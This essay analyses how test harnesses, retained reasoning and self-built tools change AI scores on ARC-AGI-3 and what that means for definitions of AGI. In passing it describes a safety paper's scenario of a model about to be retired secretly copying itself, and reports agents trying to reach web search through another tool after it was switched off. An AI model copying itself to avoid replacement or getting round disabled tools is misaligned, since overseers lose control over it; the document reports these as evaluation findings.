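In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the minimal harness was partly responsible for low scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, which seemed odd for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had looked for the causes of such failures in earlier models by comparing their reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. OpenAI's researchers read some of Sol's attempts and blamed much of its confusion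 on two features of the harness.

One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before each reply, in text the user normally doesn't see. Suppose that on move 12 the model works out that a red bar turns whenever the player crosses a blue square, and plans its next six moves around this. It then replies with one action and perhaps a short note. On move 13 it can see its earlier actions and notes, but it has lost the discovery about the bar and the other five planned moves unless the note mentioned them. The model has to work out the game again, and it may reach a different answer.

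The other feature was *rolling truncation*, in which the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 boards. People needed about 50 actions to complete a level of one public game. A model could easily lose the start of a level, including its early experiments with the keys, before finishing it.

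OpenAI replaced both features with settings from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The new setup kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction to summarise the record when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

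The fall in the amount of text fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that remembers the rules doesn't have to work them out again before each move. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of human games that the average tester scored 48%. The settings raised Sol's score from about a quarter of that to about four-fifths.

OpenAI's results warrant some caution because it tested its own model on public games and gave no separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction. Separate scores would help show how much each contributed, which matters because the arguments for allowing them differ.

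The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its approach as the way to compare companies fairly, with no settings specific to one provider. Chollet ruled out custom harnesses but would accept general settings in a company's programming interface, and he acknowledged a possible parity problem. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had been using an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already in Anthropic's, which would mean the companies hadn't been tested on equal terms.

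### Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's agent

A few days before OpenAI's post, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.16%. ARC Prize tested the model only at its "High" reasoning setting because time was short. NVIDIA later announced that the same model had scored 100% as part of AVO, an agent system it had developed to make graphics-chip software run faster.

AVO can edit and run code, and its persistent memory keeps results and reasoning beyond a single context window. A supervisor monitors whether the main agent is stuck or repeating itself, and can suggest another approach. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected AVO to the games through a new interface that gave it each board as text without explaining the rules or the goal. AVO finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions. VISTA, another agent system that used Opus 5, had finished the same levels in 7,542 actions.

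NVIDIA says the 30% and 100% scores don't directly measure AVO's contribution, because the two tests used different reasoning settings and different agent systems. The 70-point difference therefore can't all be credited to AVO, even though NVIDIA's subtitle describes a rise from a 30% baseline. NVIDIA also says its comparison with VISTA isn't controlled.

The tests also used different games. NVIDIA's score is for the public set, and ARC Prize's is for the semi-private set. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the public games are "materially easier", but in its current testing policy ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Sol's scores in the minimal harness, 13.3% on the public set and an official 7.8% on the semi-private set, fit the paper better. Either way, nobody can tell how much of the difference between 30% and 100% comes from AVO.

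Other evidence suggests that Opus 5 can score much higher than 30% with help. It reportedly scored 99.95% with a harness from Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents. The harness, whose code is public, saves the current board in one file and adds it to a history in another. The model searches the history and writes small programs with ordinary file and command-line tools. The score is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the method resembles the Duke harness, and AVO also preserves what the agent has learned.

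More elaborate harnesses don't always help. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning competition entry by Tufa Labs, which ran a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and dropped the oldest messages as a game went on. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse. It attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives the clearest comparison. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in both the Standard harness and a new *Provider Adapter harness*, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. It tested all six of Astra's settings for how much the model reasons before it replies. Each cell gives the score and the cost of the run.

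| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

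The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, switching harnesses changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned in the Standard harness, but every score in the Provider Adapter harness was above 96%. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, not an average, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

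Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the combinations of game and reasoning setting that it solved in both harnesses. The run that scored 99.9% still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI agents to need many more actions than people, even in games the agents could finish. It now finds that once a frontier model has understood a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so losing track of the rules is especially damaging.

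The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had none to retain, and the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter kept the history. This is an inference, because ARC Prize didn't test the features separately and can't inspect the reasoning state that the adapter preserves.

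It's also odd that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness. This may be because the harness keeps only the model's visible reply. With private reasoning off, the model may work through the problem in its reply, where the harness preserves it, while at the low setting it may work privately and lose that work. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, but it would fit what OpenAI found in July.

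### Was it the harness or the model?

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did so too, and points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. (TNW's article nevertheless says that NVIDIA's harness "took" Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, which is another mismatched comparison.)

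TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's test, well below Astra's score without them. The scores are for different sets of games, so the exact difference means little, but it would be hard to explain Astra's results by its harness alone. Astra was much better at the games than Sol, and it also gained more from retained reasoning and compaction.

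Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both are partly true, because customers can switch the features on for Astra but rival companies can't run their own models on OpenAI's servers. But rivals can offer equivalent features, and ARC Prize's policy defines the adapter as whatever context management the model's provider has designed.

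ARC Prize now reports both scores, labeled separately, on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* because it thinks the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

This is a change from March, when ARC Prize meant to keep harnesses off the official leaderboard altogether. It wanted to exclude help with these particular games and to treat every company identically, and a single bare harness seemed to do both. But retained reasoning contains no advice about the games, so excluding it serves only the aim of identical treatment, since each company's version works differently.

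ARC Prize had partly expected this. Its paper predicted that AI companies would build the most general ideas from harness research into their own products, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning. Outside researchers first used special prompts to get models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built this into o1.

Later results suggest that the adapter score no longer separates the strongest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Tufa Labs' score isn't comparable with either of Astra's, because competitors design their systems for the benchmark and must be able to run them offline.

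### Is retained memory a tool or part of the model?

Retained reasoning is text the model produced on earlier moves, which the harness leaves where the model can read it. Strictly speaking, it is neither part of the model nor a tool, since it isn't in the trained network and the model doesn't call it as it would call a calculator. Under an intrinsic-capability definition, the relevant question is whether retained reasoning is task-specific outside help.

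Judging by where the solution came from, it seems clear that the model deserves the credit even when the harness keeps its reasoning between moves. The model wrote that reasoning itself after it had started the game, and nobody supplied a strategy. Human testers also kept their private thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize says in its policy that it tries to use exactly the same procedure for people and AI systems, but a person tested under the Standard harness's conditions would forget every thought after each move and have to continue from whatever they had said aloud. Few people would regard that as a fair test of planning ability.

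ARC Prize can reply that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, so a good enough system could record everything it needs. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra's result partly supports this. It invented a compact notation for object positions, the rules it had found and its remaining planned moves, and scored 62.7% with those notes. Deciding what to write down is a real skill, and it matters when one agent must hand over work to another. But a failure in the Standard harness could mean that a model can't work out the game or that it takes poor notes. The adapter score is better evidence about planning because it largely rules out poor notes as the cause of failure.

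Compaction is harder to judge. A model's summary of its own history is a kind of note, but if a stronger model or a specially written program produces the summary, that system is selecting what mattered in the game, which could be a large part of solving it. Outsiders can't see these details on the companies' servers. This is partly true of the Standard harness too, since the ARC-AGI-3 paper concedes that a model might be using its maker's tools behind the interface. A company that wants full credit for its adapter score should say what writes the summaries and show that the summariser wasn't prepared for these games.

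Neither feature provides the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 lacked. Keeping a train of thought through one game is closer to working memory than to long-term memory. A model could score 100% with the adapter and still remember nothing about the conference speakers' diets in a new session.

An intrinsic definition, which requires a minimal interface that is the same for every task, also needs a clear meaning for *minimal*. If it means the fewest features, the Standard harness qualifies and Astra's score is 62.7%. If it means the least knowledge of the task, the adapter qualifies too, because OpenAI uses the same two settings for ordinary conversations and for programming. The second meaning fits these definitions better, since their purpose is to exclude other people's solutions rather than the system's own thoughts. On that reading, 99.9% is a fair measure of what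 Astra itself could do on these games. AVO's 100% is harder to classify, because its builders took parts of the interface from a harness made for ARC-AGI-3 and added a supervisor to intervene when the agent got stuck.

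## Which tools should a test of general intelligence allow?

ARC Prize tests GPT-6 Astra under two rules about what the model may use, and publishes a score for each. Some other testers let engineers build the best harness they can, while others test what the model can build for itself. A model can do very well under one of these rules and only moderately well under another, so anyone making a claim about AGI has to specify which rule they are using.

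| Rule | What the model gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common harness | The same minimal interface as every other model | How do models compare when none gets special help? |
| Product settings | The memory and other features its maker provides | What will a customer get? |
| Best harness | Anything that any engineer can build | How much has anyone managed to get out of the model? |
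| Self-built tools | A general-purpose computer, and whatever the model makes with it | Can the system equip itself for new work? |

### The same harness for everyone

ARC Prize uses a common harness to compare companies, because this prevents one company's engineers from preparing a model better than another's. But even a minimal harness can affect the result, so a test that uses one doesn't measure the model's ability alone. Every harness has to do something when the record of a long task outgrows the model's context window, and what it does can make the task impossible.

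*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) demonstrated this with short artificial tasks. The agent sees a fact, works through routine steps, and then needs the fact to choose among ten options. In one version it can look the fact up again by taking an extra step, and in another it can't. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, attempted 200 tasks of each kind in two harnesses. One harness kept the full history, and the other kept only the most recent messages, up to 24,000 tokens.

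| Harness | Fact can be looked up again | Fact can't be looked up again |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Recent messages only | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

Random guessing would have got about 20 right. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it scored zero once the fact was gone because it did not guess.

As Lencevicius acknowledges, it is unsurprising that an agent fails after the harness deletes its only copy of a fact. The more useful result is that the same deletion did no harm when the agent could recover the fact. An agent organising a conference can revisit a hall's website if it loses the price, but it may not be able to recover what a caterer offered over the phone. In ARC-AGI-3, which falls between these cases, a model that forgets what a key does can press it again, but the extra move lowers its score.

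To reduce this problem, the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 includes a sentence inviting the model to repeat anything it may need later. When Lencevicius added the same sentence to the harness that kept only recent messages, Luna's success on the unrecoverable facts rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of the tasks, but it used the fact correctly every time they did, so its weakness was in deciding what to write down. A common harness of this kind therefore tests note-taking along with other abilities, and a low score doesn't show which ability was lacking.

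### The features that come with the product

OpenAI argued in July for testing models with the settings its customers use, and Burnell and colleagues also favour including a system's built-in tools. Kapoor and colleagues' *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) earlier presented the view that a test of capability measures the complete system. Testing the complete system is the right rule for someone choosing a product, but it is less helpful for explaining a score, because the features are bundled together and some run on the company's servers, where outsiders can't see them.

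Lencevicius examined the parts of such a bundle separately for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, moving from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness in steps on four ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Harness | Oldest messages | Invitation to take notes | Earlier private reasoning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Standard with summaries | Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
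| Summaries, no invitation | Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Kept | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped messages with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, even though the model still lost its private reasoning after every move. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and keeping the private reasoning raised it by 36. Notes and retained reasoning may partly serve the same purpose, so a model with one would need the other less.

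The evidence for these figures is thin. Each combination has one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games on which the official harnesses were already known to differ greatly. Two runs of one game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. After another run ended in an error, Lencevicius changed a limit on the length of summaries and replaced that run. Counting the earlier run would reduce the share of the gap credited to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. The large effect of summaries doesn't depend on that choice, but it was measured on only one model and four games.

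### The best harness anyone can build

A safety tester may want to know the most that a model could do when skilled people use it. Trying to find this out is called *elicitation*, and it includes writing better prompts, adding tools and redesigning the harness. NVIDIA and other harness builders effectively do the same when they report the highest score they can get from an existing model.

The harness around a model can raise its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games to nearly 100%. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) collects several results for models older than Astra. With Tycho, a harness in which the model builds and repairs a program that simulates the game, the reported score is 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With another harness, Retrodict, Sol's reported score is 99.86%, at about $26 per game. OpenAI's two settings had raised Sol's score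 only to 38.3%. The builders of a harness called Schema report 98.98% for a pair of Claude models that scored 42.83% in the ordinary Claude Code harness.

These scores show that the models can finish the games with enough help, but not how much the help contributed. Tycho's developers chose among four designs by testing an earlier Claude model on all 25 public games, and Retrodict's developer also made earlier attempts on all of them. The final scores therefore come from games that had already influenced the choice of harness.

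A low score is even less conclusive, because someone may still find a better harness. This uncertainty is acceptable for a safety test, which aims to avoid underestimating a model, but not for a definition of AGI that is supposed to be testable.

### Tests that come with their tools

Some benchmarks avoid much of this argument by making the tools part of the task. GAIA's questions require web browsing and work with files, so withholding a browser would make little sense. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 practical tasks done at a computer's command line, which human programmers would use too.

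The harness matters less on some other agent tests than on ARC-AGI-3, so its enormous effects there are not a good guide to agent tests in general. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve at all. Exgentic, a broader comparison, tested five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks without customising the designs for each benchmark. Rodionov (2026) reports in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* that among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of design, although the design still mattered for any given model.

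Removing the tools altogether creates a different problem, because a bare model's answers may not predict what the same model does as an agent. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call the assumption that these answers do predict agent behavior *scaffold-generalization*. Their paper is about safety, specifically a system's *propensities* (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do).

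They illustrate the assumption with a model that is about to be retired. In a questionnaire, the model reads that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. An agent working inside the company would instead see an email about the update among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a list of files, and would have to work out that the update concerned it. It could also respond in many more ways than yes or no.

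Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare models and agents on their inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing. They think a difference in any of these could change behaviour, but they call their case preliminary and accept that the question is open.

Their argument also applies fairly well to planning, though they don't extend it that far. For example, a model could pass Hendrycks and colleagues' trip-planning question and still overlook the one email in 60 that says the conference hall is closing for repairs. The question could also underestimate a model, since an agent can correct a bad first plan when a booking fails but a model without tools can't.

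### What did the human testers have?

A test that compares AI models with people needs a rule about which tools each may use. ARC Prize based its human baseline on about 500 members of the public, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It therefore treats the results of a model that uses code as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

However, neither official harness reproduces the testers' conditions. The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning but lets the model keep written notes, which the testers couldn't keep. The adapter keeps the reasoning, but also an exact record of recent boards, which few people could memorise. The testers also had less time. They attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, whereas Lencevicius ran Gemini under the benchmark's limit of 12 hours per game.

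People with notepads would probably waste fewer moves, and a programmer with a laptop and an afternoon might write a program to solve a maze. It would be easy to find out how much such tools matter. At ARC Prize's rates, having ten people try each of the 55 semi-private games with a notepad would cost about $7,000 before bonuses, much less than any of its test runs of Astra.

Which tools each side should have depends on the claim being tested. A tester should take code away from the system to show that it learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as an unaided person, but should give a professional a computer too when the claim is that the system could replace that professional. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is strong evidence for the claim about unaided learning, but little evidence of how Astra compares with a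 person who has a computer, because nobody in the baseline had one.

### The tools Astra made for itself

Testing what a system can build for itself partly satisfies both sides of the debate. The system gets tools, as the tool-dependent definition requires, but nobody else supplies the solution, which addresses the main worry behind intrinsic definitions.

ARC Prize observed this kind of tool-building when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness with a sandbox for running code. Astra made a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, models of the rules, search algorithms and planners. In TU93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols' movements, and it used a separate program to check its predictions against what happened.

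Nobody had told Astra that there would be guards, so it deserves the credit for the combat program. PRO-LONG's designers also deserve some credit for giving Astra a complete, structured record of the game and a way to search it with code, but the record and search would be just as useful in a game without guards. ARC Prize's account gives no score for the runs, so they are evidence of how Astra works but not of how much its tools helped.

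### Building a harness in advance

Astra wrote those programs while it was playing. Human harness engineers have a harder job, because they try to prepare good tools for games they haven't seen. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models could take over that job. In their view, if engineers have to redesign the harness for every new task, the engineers are doing the learning.

Each model worked in OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness, with Python, some scientific libraries and a description of the ARC-AGI-3 interface, but no strategies or worked examples. It had to write a complete harness through which the same model would then play. After the harness had played five practice games, the model received the scores and detailed records and could revise its code. It could revise again after another round. Lehmann and Vahdati then tested every version on 20 other public games, which had no influence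 on the revisions. They ran the whole process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 harnesses.

| Model and effort | First version, mean score | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 83 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 12 | 15 |
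| Claude Fable 5, high | 21 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0 | 0 |

Sol, Opus 5 and Astra all score close to 100% in the best harness available to each. With harnesses they built themselves, Astra scored more than twice as much as the other two. Requiring models to build their own harnesses therefore makes it possible to measure a large difference between them that doesn't show up when each uses the best one available.

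The revisions raised scores by 8.4 points on the practice games but only 2.8 on unseen games, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average benefit could be zero. On the unseen games, 15 of the 27 harnesses improved and 12 got worse. Some of those changes are noise, because one unchanged harness scored between 43 and 55 when Lehmann and Vahdati ran it ten times. But when they repeated the tests for three harnesses, a gain of about 30 points and a loss of about 17 both persisted.

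The models also never left a harness unchanged. They could have kept the old version, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Keeping whichever version did best on the practice games would have raised the average gain on the unseen games from 2.8 to 4.5 points and cut the number of harnesses that got worse from 12 to five. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs an independent test. It is plausible, though, and suggests a weakness in planning, because the models had evidence that some of their changes had failed but didn't undo them.

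Harnesses built by human engineers still scored much higher with some models. At the same effort setting, Opus 5 averaged 40 in its own harnesses and 100 in Tycho on the same 20 games. Part of that 60-point gap reflects a difference in computation, because the instructions told the models to use it economically, and Opus 5's harnesses called the model only about 18 times per game, compared with roughly 600 in Tycho. But spending alone doesn't explain the engineers' advantage, since two of Sol's first harnesses cost more per game than Retrodict and scored only about 44.

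### Rewriting the harness or trying again

A model that keeps improving its harness also gets repeated attempts at the task, and those attempts alone might explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving each method the same budget of five attempts. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench. In one condition the models had to judge their own work, and in the other they could see whether it passed the benchmark's tests. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. In the condition with tests, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts solved it.

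| Method | Model judges its own work | Model sees the test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Rewriting the harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Simple retries did best in both conditions. Wang and colleagues also let the models develop a shared harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. That version solved 63.2% of them on average, the same as the original harness. A company that reported only the rise from 67.6% to 79.0% would have made a gain from repeated attempts look like the result of a better harness design.

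The results on ARC-AGI-3 were very different. Wang and colleagues took VISTA, a strong existing harness, and removed its memory features. One group of agents could revise only its approach to the game, while the other could also rewrite its memory, instructions and tools as it played. Both had 2,000 actions per game. Rewriting the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2.

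Better memory explains only part of this, because agents that could rewrite only their memory scored 59.3 and 25.9. Agents that could also write tools made them for jobs such as comparing two boards and marking routes. Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 on the game TR87 but fell from 100 to 74.3 on SB26, so the tools didn't always help. The budget counted actions in the game rather than thinking, so the agents that wrote tools may also have done more thinking.

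Wang and colleagues suggest that games like these leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench and give much more detailed feedback. But Lehmann and Vahdati found little benefit from revision in the same games. The main difference is probably when the models made their revisions. In Wang and colleagues' study, they improved a harness for the game they were playing, while in Lehmann and Vahdati's they had to use experience of some games to prepare for others. Current models seem much better at the first task. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and starting points, and Wang and colleagues counted the best score an agent reached at any time during a run.

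A model that makes its own tools during the task may meet the tool-dependent definition, since one plain harness can still serve for every task. But the model can't yet reliably carry its improvements over to the next task, as people would expect a good employee to do.

### One agent for mazes, games and office computers

Rodionov tested a plain harness of this kind. The agent was based on OpenAI's Codex and had a command line, Python and a file store. Its code, tools and general instructions stayed the same across ARC-AGI-3, Terminal-Bench and AGI Maze, a set of hidden labyrinths. For ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov compared it with a version designed for that benchmark.

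| Model and effort | General agent | General agent, told to stop and report problems | ARC-AGI-3 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

The instruction to stop and report problems raised the score with every model, although nobody read the reports and a script only reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue. The instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, but made little consistent difference on Terminal-Bench.

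The specialised agent's lead over the improved general agent shrank from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to seven with Sol at maximum effort. This may mean that stronger models need less help, but scores above 91 also left less room for improvement. By Rodionov's measure, the specialised agent also cost about 46% more to run at Sol's maximum setting, so some of its lead may come from extra computation.

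The specialised agent had a better routine, but no additional information about the rules of the games. For example, the general agent's instructions already said to restart after losing a game and to avoid restarting otherwise. When Rodionov had a script make that decision instead, the general agent recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap. Evidently, an agent can have the right information and tools without using them well, so a test that supplies both will still measure how well agents use them.

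The same is true of experience. GPT-5.5 did worse in a labyrinth after working through seven tutorial labyrinths. At extra-high effort, its score fell from 63.3 to 58.4, while Sol's rose from 60.4 to 62.6.

Sol's results also support the idea that models are better at making tools during a task than before it. At extra-high effort, Sol scored 70.8 in the general agent, where it could write programs as it played, and 42 in the harnesses it had built beforehand for Lehmann and Vahdati. The second score excludes the five practice games and reflects the instruction to economise, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

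Rules about tools can be hard to enforce. Rodionov switched off Codex's web search, but another tool still provided it, and agents tried to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs. Checking the settings alone would not have revealed these attempts, but Rodionov found them in the logs and discarded all five groups of runs that contained them.

### How much did the harness contribute?

When a score rises, there is often no single answer to how much of the improvement came from the harness, because a harness's effect depends on the model using it.

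Lehmann and Vahdati showed this by swapping harnesses between models. Terra and Luna, the weaker players, scored only one to six points more with harnesses that Sol had built than with their own, and 19 to 26 points less than Sol did with the same harnesses. Sonnet 5's harnesses held Sol back. Sol scored only one or two points more with them than Sonnet did, and about 25 points less than it did with its own harnesses.

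To separate these effects, a tester needs to run at least two models in each of two harnesses. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Gain from the rich harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Gain from using model B | 30 | 60 | |

The *main effect* of the harness is its average gain across the two models, (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points. The main effect of the model is (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45 points. The *interaction* is how much the gain from the harness depends on the model, 40 − 10 = 30 points. An interaction of zero would mean the rich harness helped both models equally.

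Suppose a company sold model A in the plain harness last year and now sells model B in the rich harness. The score has risen from 20 to 90, a gain of 70 points. If we change the harness first, it adds 10 points and the new model adds 60, so the harness contributed 14% of the gain. If we change the model first, it adds 30 points and the harness adds 40, so the harness contributed 57%. Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores.

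Averaging the harness's share of the gain over the two orders gives 36%. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that 36% is the true share. Another option is to credit 10 points to the harness, 30 to the model and 30 to the combination. The order would not matter if model B scored only 60 in the rich harness, because the harness would then add 10 of the 40 points, or 25%, either way.

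Lencevicius's percentages for Gemini also depend on the order of the changes. The experiment removed the invitation to take notes before it restored the private reasoning, and it never tested a harness with both. If notes and retained reasoning serve partly the same purpose, restoring the reasoning first would have given it a smaller percentage.

A tester can avoid the problem by publishing all four scores rather than a percentage. Each score should come with its cost, the number of runs, the tools allowed, who built the harness, and whether they had seen the tasks. Readers who want equal treatment can then compare the models in the plain harness, and customers can look at the score for the combination being sold.

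Each combination needs several runs because an interaction is harder to measure than a single score. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of four points, about what Lehmann and Vahdati found for one harness, an interaction calculated from one run of each of the four combinations has a standard deviation of eight. The invented 30-point interaction would still be clear, but a 10-point interaction could easily be due to chance. With four runs of each combination, the interaction's standard deviation falls to four.

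## Which systems count as AGI under each definition?

Whether a system is AGI depends on the definition used, even when we have a complete set of scores with the harness and cost of every run. Systems already on sale count as AGI under some of the main definitions but not others.

### Four systems, five definitions

In the table, "alone" means that a model has a minimal interface and no tools. A "strong harness" is one like AVO or Tycho, whose builders report that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The tool-dependent definition requires a list of tasks, and the table assumes one that includes ordinary computer work as well as games. To pass, a system must reach the threshold on every task, in a harness that someone has tested. For "Levels of AGI", a yes means at least the Competent level.

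| Definition | GPT-5 without tools | Claude Opus 5 alone | Claude Opus 5 in a strong harness | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dependent, 50% | No: can't carry out its plans | No: can't carry out its plans | Undecided: reported scores are for games | No: averages 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Tool-dependent, 80% | No: as above | No: as above | Undecided: as above | No: averages 72.6% or less on four agent tests |
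| Tool-dependent, 99% | No: as above | No: as above | Undecided: also too few runs | No: as at 80% |
| Psychometric | No: 57% | Undecided: no score | Undecided: no score | Undecided: no score |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No: 18% at most on ARC-AGI-2 | No: 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 | Undecided: 100%, but only on public games | Undecided: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Levels of AGI | No: Emerging | Undecided: no placement | Undecided: no placement | Undecided: no placement |
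| Chen and colleagues | Yes: they accept current systems | Yes, by extension | Yes, by extension | Yes, by extension |

GPT-5 and Opus 5 fail the tool-dependent definition when they have no tools, because a model that can only return text can't book a hall. This is a weak criticism, since a supporter of the definition would have given them tools. But GPT-5 would probably fail even with tools, because it never succeeded at some of METR's tasks.

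The three noes for Astra follow from its average scores. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for Astra on four tests of agents: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A system with at least a 50% chance of completing every task in a test would average at least 50%, so AutomationBench must include tasks that Astra completes less than half the time. All four averages are below 80%, so every test must include tasks that Astra completes less than 80% of the time.

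Those results are for the harnesses OpenAI used, so a supporter could reply that a better harness might bring every task above 50%. After Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3, nobody can rule that out. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd considers a similar reply, that current models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. Even if they aren't, he says, building the software is a big part of the challenge, so we don't have AGI until someone has built it. By this reasoning, only existing harnesses should count, and a model could become AGI as soon as an engineer finishes the right one.

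A shorter list of tasks could reverse this conclusion. If the list contained only the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra would probably pass at 50% with the Provider Adapter harness, because an average of 99.9% means no game scored below about 92%. Showing 99% reliability would be harder. Opus 5's perfect scores on the 25 public games don't show it, because an agent with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 25 about 28% of the time.

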